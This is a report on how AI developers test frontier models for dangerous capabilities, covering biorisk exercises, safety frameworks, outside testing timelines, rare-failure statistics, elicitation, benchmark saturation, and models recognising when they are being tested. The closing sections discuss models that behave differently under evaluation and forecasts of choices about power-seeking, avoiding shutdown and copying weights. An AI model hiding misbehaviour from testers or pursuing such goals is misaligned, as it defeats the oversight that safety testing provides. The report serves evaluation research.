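Part of the evidence came from another 16-hour exercise with human teams. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths, a group of metals. Neither is a weapon against people, so the results bear on the threshold only indirectly. In the system card, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic gives these findings:

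| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, against 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Team with the highest overall score | Bacteriophage experts |

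The first two rows measure speed. If a working day has eight hours, 15 days is 120 hours, so the model let people do the work more than seven times as fast. But a team that can wait a few weeks and could have produced the plan anyway does not need the extra speed. CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace a specialist, and the last two rows suggest that it could not. No plan looked very feasible, and a team of specialists did best. In the exercise with Mythos 5, however, two of the three pairs without a specialist had beaten all the specialists. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were so few teams and each exercise used a different problem.

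The graders' comments are a better reason for Anthropic's decision. They said Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only superficially relevant and overstated the originality of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered. A world-leading specialist is valuable largely for that judgement. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily count as a weakness of the model. Better software might improve the results without new training.

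Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold and thinks this modest improvement is unlikely to have made the difference, but objects that Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up a little, and then judges by intuition, without having said which number would have changed the answer. Mowshowitz expects that someone will one day find a way round the failings that currently hold these models back, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

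Anthropic once tried to build in such a warning. An earlier version of its policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests should show a model would stay safely below a threshold even if the scale of training grew sixfold. In its 2024 review, the company admitted that one set of tests had not been designed to establish this, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as training grew. Mowshowitz worries that capabilities could stop improving smoothly, or that a new way of using an existing model could suddenly remove its main weakness.

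The exercise has one advantage over a simple score, because it records why the plans failed. If graders no longer found errors of judgement in an exercise with a future model, Anthropic would have a clear sign that the main barrier had gone. But it would first have to run the exercise on that model with tools as good as an attacker's, and such exercises are hard to repeat. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of the evidence for the same decision about the previous model came from exercises with people. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, in which a model designs RNA sequences, came from the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

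Another response is to act before a model reaches the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons with Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The paper proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, each tied to an obstacle that a model helps people overcome. For example, Anthropic could announce that it would extend its safeguards once a team without specialists produced a plan that graders scored above 5 for feasibility. That would answer Mowshowitz's question about which number matters, although a sudden jump could still carry a model past several levels between exercises.

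### What sets off a check in three frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by the time GovAI published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define dangerous levels of capability and match them with safeguards, but they differ in what triggers a check.

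Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the newest version Anthropic (2026) listed in early December. It requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all released models and any models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than earlier ones. If Anthropic finds between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of these kinds, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. A separate analysis is also required when Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic still issues system cards with new models, but a new release does not in itself require a new risk report.

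The rewrite also ended what many readers had taken for a promise to pause. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It can also choose to pause in other circumstances.

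In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies respond. The new policy is more candid but gives less assurance in a close race between companies, when the pressure to release quickly is likely to be strongest.

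OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires the company to assess any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks it hasn't already dealt with. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer outside the company, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further. It can also include systems that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

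OpenAI tracks model capabilities in three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. At "High" capability, a model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. At "Critical" capability, a model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well. If OpenAI found a High capability halfway through training, it could therefore continue training and build its filters before launch. If it found a Critical capability, it would have to protect the model immediately, because filters on the public product don't prevent theft or misuse inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

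In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training. These tests did not depend on plans to release a model. The September 2025 version relies on early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a "critical capability level". Once a model reaches such a level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before any external launch. For advanced levels of automated AI research, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

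| Framework | What sets off a check | What the company requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months since the last risk report, or a model with significantly greater capability or risk | An analysis of the model's risks if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| OpenAI, version of April 2025 | A planned deployment or major change that could reach a new threshold | Sufficient safeguards for a model with High capability |
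| Google DeepMind, version of September 2025 | Early-warning tests, then an external launch or some large-scale internal use | An adequate safety case for a model at a critical capability level |

All three frameworks leave important judgements to the company. Anthropic decides whether a new model is "significantly" more capable, OpenAI decides whether a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold, and Google DeepMind decides whether an alert means that a model has reached a critical level. Some governments now require large developers to publish such frameworks, but the developers still have discretion in applying them.

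### When the calendar sets the date

Tying a safety check to a release gives testers a deadline and a clear question to answer, because someone must decide whether to release the model. It also creates pressure to finish, since the company has usually planned a launch and its customers may be waiting. A model that the company never releases may not be checked at all.

A check repeated every few months avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers both released and unreleased models, and examines how the company monitors what models do when used internally. A report of this scope can also consider the combined risk from everything the company is running, which is difficult in a document about a single product.

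The drawback is that companies do not release models on the same schedule as these reports. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, all after the August report. If the company took the full six months allowed, the next report would appear in February 2027, when Mythos 5.1 would have been on the market for more than five months. Until then, outsiders would depend on system cards and any separate analysis that Anthropic published. A periodic report is also not tied to a decision about whether to launch a particular model. By the time it reveals a problem, customers may have been using the model for months, so the company would have to withdraw or restrict the model instead of delaying its release.

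A fixed interval can also rush testers. Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat its tests every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff were still improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. The company said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid hurried work. But AI now improves more in six months than it did in 2024. METR's tests in November 2026 suggest that the length of software task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would roughly triple in six months.

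Neither kind of trigger is enough alone, and Anthropic tries to combine them in its rule for analyses between reports. The rule works well as long as the company recognises a significant increase in capability when it happens. Mowshowitz's doubt about the biology tests applies here too, because an increase that the tests miss would not trigger the extra analysis.

### How long outside testers get

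Developers and evaluators sometimes disclose how long outside testing lasted before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these figures. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and a person checked parts of it. The list omits the many models with no published duration. The table gives a selection and adds two more recent cases from METR at the end.

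| Model and date of release | External evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
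| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most testing methods and severe risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. Testing periods have not shortened steadily, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024, but a trend is hard to establish because the evaluators and questions also varied.

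In July 2026 Axios reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with a limit on requests, so they could do much less than a week of testing in a week of access. Such short access was not universal, since METR had ten business days in September.

An evaluator who gets very little time with a model may have nothing useful to report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo expected that suitable experiments would take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one on 5 February.

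The invented figures from the earlier calculation give a rough estimate of the value of more testing time. Extending a test from 10 to 20 business days adds 14 calendar days. If the release has to wait, the loss is 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. The probability that a model is dangerous is 0.05, and a dangerous model does total harm of 220, so each percentage point added to the chance of catching it reduces expected harm by 0.11. The extra two weeks are worthwhile if they raise that chance by at least about 13 points. They may not delay the release if evaluators start earlier, while the company is still running its own tests.

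Starting earlier has a different drawback, because evaluators may test a slightly different model from the one released. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic had more than six weeks to act on those findings, but any further training during that time could have changed the model.

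The information that evaluators receive can matter as much as the time they have. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and used its own tests as a supplement. That was a sensible use of ten days, but the result depends partly on Anthropic's honesty and on how well the company knows its own model.

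Evaluators also depend on companies for access. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. METR worked on these models without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summaries before publication. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stressed that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds. A system card that names an outside evaluator may therefore contain no independent check of whether the company complied with its thresholds.

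Some outside reviews now take place separately from model releases. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report without a launch deadline. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. METR had far more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help competitors. With more time and access, evaluators can reach better-informed conclusions, but readers may have to take those conclusions on trust.

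### A trial that took months

The biology exercises measure only what people can plan with a model's help. The most direct way to test whether they could carry out the plan is to have people do laboratory work, some with the model and some without, and compare the results. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

Researchers recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance and judged the work without knowing which group each participant belonged to. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in ability from the start. Such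 differences are a problem for exercises with only a few teams.

AI help made no significant difference to the main result. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Only about nine people in total completed the set, so the trial could have detected only a large effect on completion. AI may have helped with individual tasks. The group with AI did better on four of the five, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

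The study appeared in February 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It provided good evidence about the models it tested, but people were already replacing those with newer models, for which the evidence was much weaker. The study does not contradict Anthropic's later judgement that Mythos 5 could give significant help with known weapons, since that model came out about a year after the trial began. It also has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams with trained scientists.

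No company could hold back every model for a trial like this one, which took about eight months from start to publication. With the invented figures, a 240-day delay would cause a loss of 24, while even a perfect test would prevent an expected harm of only 0.05 × 220 = 11. Investigators could shorten the process by keeping a laboratory, tasks and a comparison group ready for each new model, but the participants would still need weeks to do the work.

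Such a trial is more useful for interpreting the quick tests. Developers already knew that models from mid-2025 scored well on written biology questions, and the trial showed that these models did not give beginners a large advantage in the laboratory. A company that gave the same written tests to a new model could then judge its score against a known laboratory result. The comparison becomes less reliable as models improve, because a newer model may help in ways that older ones could not, for example by spotting a mistake in a photograph of an experiment.

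## What a passed test can miss

A developer can pick the right threat, run a careful test, see no sign of danger and still release a dangerous model. The dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in the test, or the testers may not have got the model to perform at its best. The model may become more capable after the test, when people give it better tools. The test may also be too easy for the newest models, so that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Any of these problems can occur even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

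### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of requests. Testers send it n requests, drawn independently from the same mix that users will send. The chance that every answer is safe is

(1 − p)^n

A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

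(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

When a model passes every test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of tests, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million similar requests a day could give about 30,000 dangerous answers a day.

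| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Possible failures a day at 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but a small test would probably miss even a fairly common problem. If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, 10,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of finding the failure, while users would encounter it about 1,000 times a day. In the earlier example with permanent harm, a test had to catch at least 27% of dangers to be worth the delay.

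The rule also holds only if testers and users send similar requests. An attacker who rewrites a request until it works may succeed against a model that answered 10,000 ordinary questions safely. Testers can imitate attacks instead, but then the bound applies only to attacks like the ones they tried.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Few developers could check 300 million answers before every release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting more information from each test request. A tester would normally record only whether one answer was safe. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the request's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model gives a dangerous answer to it. They do this either by asking many times or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. A request that the model refuses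 999 times out of 1,000 will almost certainly look harmless in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that Q(n) tends to follow a regular pattern:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 works once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18, so the riskiest request in 10,000 should work about once in 180 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 49.

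Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence.

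These experiments mostly measured the probability of one sentence of instructions, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method also worked fairly well for behaviour that nobody had asked for. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to set up a model as, say, a sales or health assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely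 one, which are the questions where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in real work.

Small risks can add up over many requests. If each of 10,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. A patient attacker may therefore not need a reliable jailbreak.

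Forecasts of this kind help a developer decide whether a filter needs more work before launch. They are less suitable for ruling out a catastrophe, because if a forecast is off by a factor of ten, a failure expected once in ten years could happen once a year. Jones and colleagues assumed that users would send the same kinds of request as the testers, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting a single day of 100 million requests from 10,000 tests means extrapolating ten times further.

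### When testers don't get the best from a model

A larger sample doesn't help if the testers use the model badly, since a capability evaluation gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The software set-up used to test a model can affect how capable it appears. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares two set-ups, Vivaria and Inspect, on the same tasks. Each provides a scaffold, the prompts and tools through which a model works on a task step by step. GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while OpenAI's o3 had 94 and 78 minutes. Both models did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR concluded that its Vivaria scaffold had helped them perform slightly better. A tester who had used only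 Inspect would have put GPT-4o's time horizon about a third lower than one who had used Vivaria.

Other comparisons found smaller effects. When METR ran three models on its larger set of tasks, the two set-ups gave almost the same time horizons. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR also found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and Codex or Claude Code, the coding products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Switching between competent set-ups therefore may not matter much.

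Adding tools and computing power can greatly raise a model's score. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that ran several copies of the model in parallel and gave them tools, scored 44.4%. Someone who tested only the plain model would have missed that 19-point gain.

Extra attempts alone can make a large difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could keep retrying the model and recognise a success might therefore complete up to two-thirds of these tasks. An attacker can often recognise a success, because a program written to break into a computer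 either works or does not.

Good elicitation takes time. METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes avoidable failures. It then runs the model about 1,000 times on a separate set of tasks, six times per task, and checks whether the model cheated or ran out of room to work. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is all the time many evaluators have before a release.

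The usual way to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities is to leave a safety margin, strengthening safeguards before a score reaches the danger level. If testers think better elicitation could double a model's time horizon, they can treat a score of 14 hours as if it were 28. This works when they can estimate how much more an expert attacker would get out of the model, but they can only measure the gains from techniques they already know. A very wide margin would cover more of the unknown techniques, but would also impose strong safeguards on many models that don't need them.

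### Improvement after the test

A developer could get the best possible performance from a model during testing and still underestimate what people will do with it a year later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a frontier model's capabilities depend on context, prompting, connected tools and the other systems it works with. All of these can change after release while the weights stay the same.

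Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed early examples of gains made after a model's initial training. Some came from better prompts, scaffolds, tools such as a web browser, or choosing the best of several answers. Others came from fine-tuning, which usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to using more than five times as much, and some to more than 20 times.

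A single technique worth a fivefold increase would use up most of a safety margin like the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's earlier policy. Two such techniques would be worth a 25-fold increase if their effects multiplied fully, but in practice the effects often overlap. These estimates are rough and come from benchmarks on which each technique was known to help. Developers have since built some of the techniques into ordinary training. For example, current models reason step by step without prompting, so users gain less by asking them to.

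Newer techniques can still add a lot to a model's abilities. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a team in which Claude Opus 4 divided up a research question and directed several copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Such teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, which made them expensive, but anyone with access to the models could have built a similar team without training anything. Research questions suit this approach because several searches can run at once. Tasks in which each step depends on the one before would probably benefit less.

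Testers can anticipate some of these gains by making the improvements themselves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as they could before the company published the weights in August 2025. They gave it a web browser and trained it on biology tasks, and separately trained it on hacking challenges. It still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both areas. This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because an attacker who downloaded the weights could do the same kind of training. But the experiment could only cover the methods and tools of 2025, and anyone who develops better ones can still apply them to the published weights.

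If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also repeat the tests when a major new tool or technique appears. A round of testing takes METR one to two weeks, so this is practical every few months. If the result is worse, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Repeated tests work less well against a technique that an attacker keeps secret, because the developer would not know what to try.

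### Tests that models have outgrown

Most tests can't keep up with the pace of new models. The 3.6-month doubling time mentioned earlier comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They also found that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) between two checks T months apart.

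| Time between checks | Growth in the longest time horizon | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

Capability grows because new models replace old ones, so a model doesn't become 1.2 times as capable during a 30-day review. Its test results describe it almost as well after a month's delay. The six-month gap between risk reports matters more. Reporting every three months would cut the growth between reports from 3.2 times to 1.8 times.

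A set of tasks that a model nearly completes cannot put an upper limit on its abilities. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person about 12 hours, according to the best estimate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer that had set its danger level at 40 hours could not have told from this result whether the model had reached it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

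Small choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks remain difficult. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had affected all its estimates. The correction lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

Harder tasks are the obvious solution, but they cost more as models improve. Suppose METR wanted 100 tasks of 27 hours each, with three experts attempting each task. That would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of work for one person. At the current pace of improvement, a set that was equally hard for the best models a year later would take about 40 years of work. METR can save money by asking experts to estimate the times instead, as it already does for many long tasks, but this makes the measurements less certain.

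Cybersecurity tests have an additional expense, because they need software flaws that the model cannot have read about. At the prices that EquiStamp's chief executive gave Axios, 50 serious unpublished flaws would cost between $2.5 million and $5 million, and testers would have to replace each one once it became public. A frontier developer suggested to EquiStamp that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it could mean probing real systems whose owners had not agreed to a test. Cisco built its own test for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. A high score doesn't even reliably show skill if companies train on the benchmark, which Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios may be happening when every model scores 95%.

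### How far forecasts can replace tests

When a direct measurement is too uncertain, a developer can extend the trend from earlier models. The trend in time horizons is steadier than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between experts would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be wrong if METR used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

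In January 2026, Cotra expected the best time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of about 15 to 40. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the original forecast. However, METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the match may be partly luck. Forecasts like this can help a developer plan when to have stronger safeguards ready, but a range of 15 to 40 hours is too wide to show that a particular model is safe.

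More fundamentally, the trend may not describe the work that matters. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train for success. It cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, an extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes. The true gap could be smaller, because Naam's comparison relies on converting a general index of benchmark scores into time horizons, and some of the tasks staff tried may have been impossible.

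If Naam is right, a developer that relies on these tests is more likely to be too cautious than to miss a danger, at least where the danger requires messy, open-ended work. Cyberattacks often don't require such work, because an attacker can immediately check whether an exploit works. Long time horizons on checkable tasks are therefore more worrying for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, where Anthropic's graders found that Mythos 5.2 still lacked expert judgement.

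Judgement is harder to measure, but it is improving too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish, so a developer has much less basis for forecasting when a model will acquire a specialist's judgement than for forecasting its progress in software.

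## Models that recognise tests, and tests built from real conversations

A developer wants to know how a model will behave with customers, but before release can only observe it in tests. If the model recognises a test, it may behave better than usual because it is likely to be graded, or worse because its actions appear to have no real consequences.

### How testers measure evaluation awareness

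The simplest method is to ask the model whether a record comes from a test or from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They chose up to five of 20 differently worded questions for each model, because wording that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A record's score was the share of these questions on which the model answered that the record came from a test.

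Li and colleagues then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question during ordinary work. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. This limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has established.

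Testers can look for signs that a model has spontaneously recognised a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A model doesn't write down everything, but developers can also examine its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in a behavioural audit, internal signals suggested awareness that the model did not mention in 6.5% of turns, while the model mentioned a test in 1.1%. Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of these cases.

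A drop in how often a model says it is being tested can be misleading. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did, although other analysis suggested that it could often still tell tests from real use.

### How common it is

The table gives figures for recent models. Apollo Research counted written remarks about being tested. Anthropic used internal signals, and counted only transcripts in which awareness appeared to influence the model's behaviour.

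| Model | Tester | Share of test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, early 2026 version | Apollo | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | 16% |
| GPT-5.5, later comparison | Apollo | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo | 50.6% |

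The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Forkast, a trade publication, reported the 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 43% for GPT-5.5. The last three rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo's two results for GPT-5.5 differ by 15 percentage points, so the figures depend on the version and the test as well as the model. Comparisons within one round of testing are more reliable, and in those Astra mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, mentioned them less often than its predecessor. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models.

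### Whether it changes behaviour

How much recognition distorts a test's results depends on what the model does once it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half the test scenarios, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.1%, one-twentieth of the true rate. This assumes that the recognised scenarios are otherwise like the rest. In practice, the most contrived scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, and testers often contrive them to provoke serious misbehaviour.

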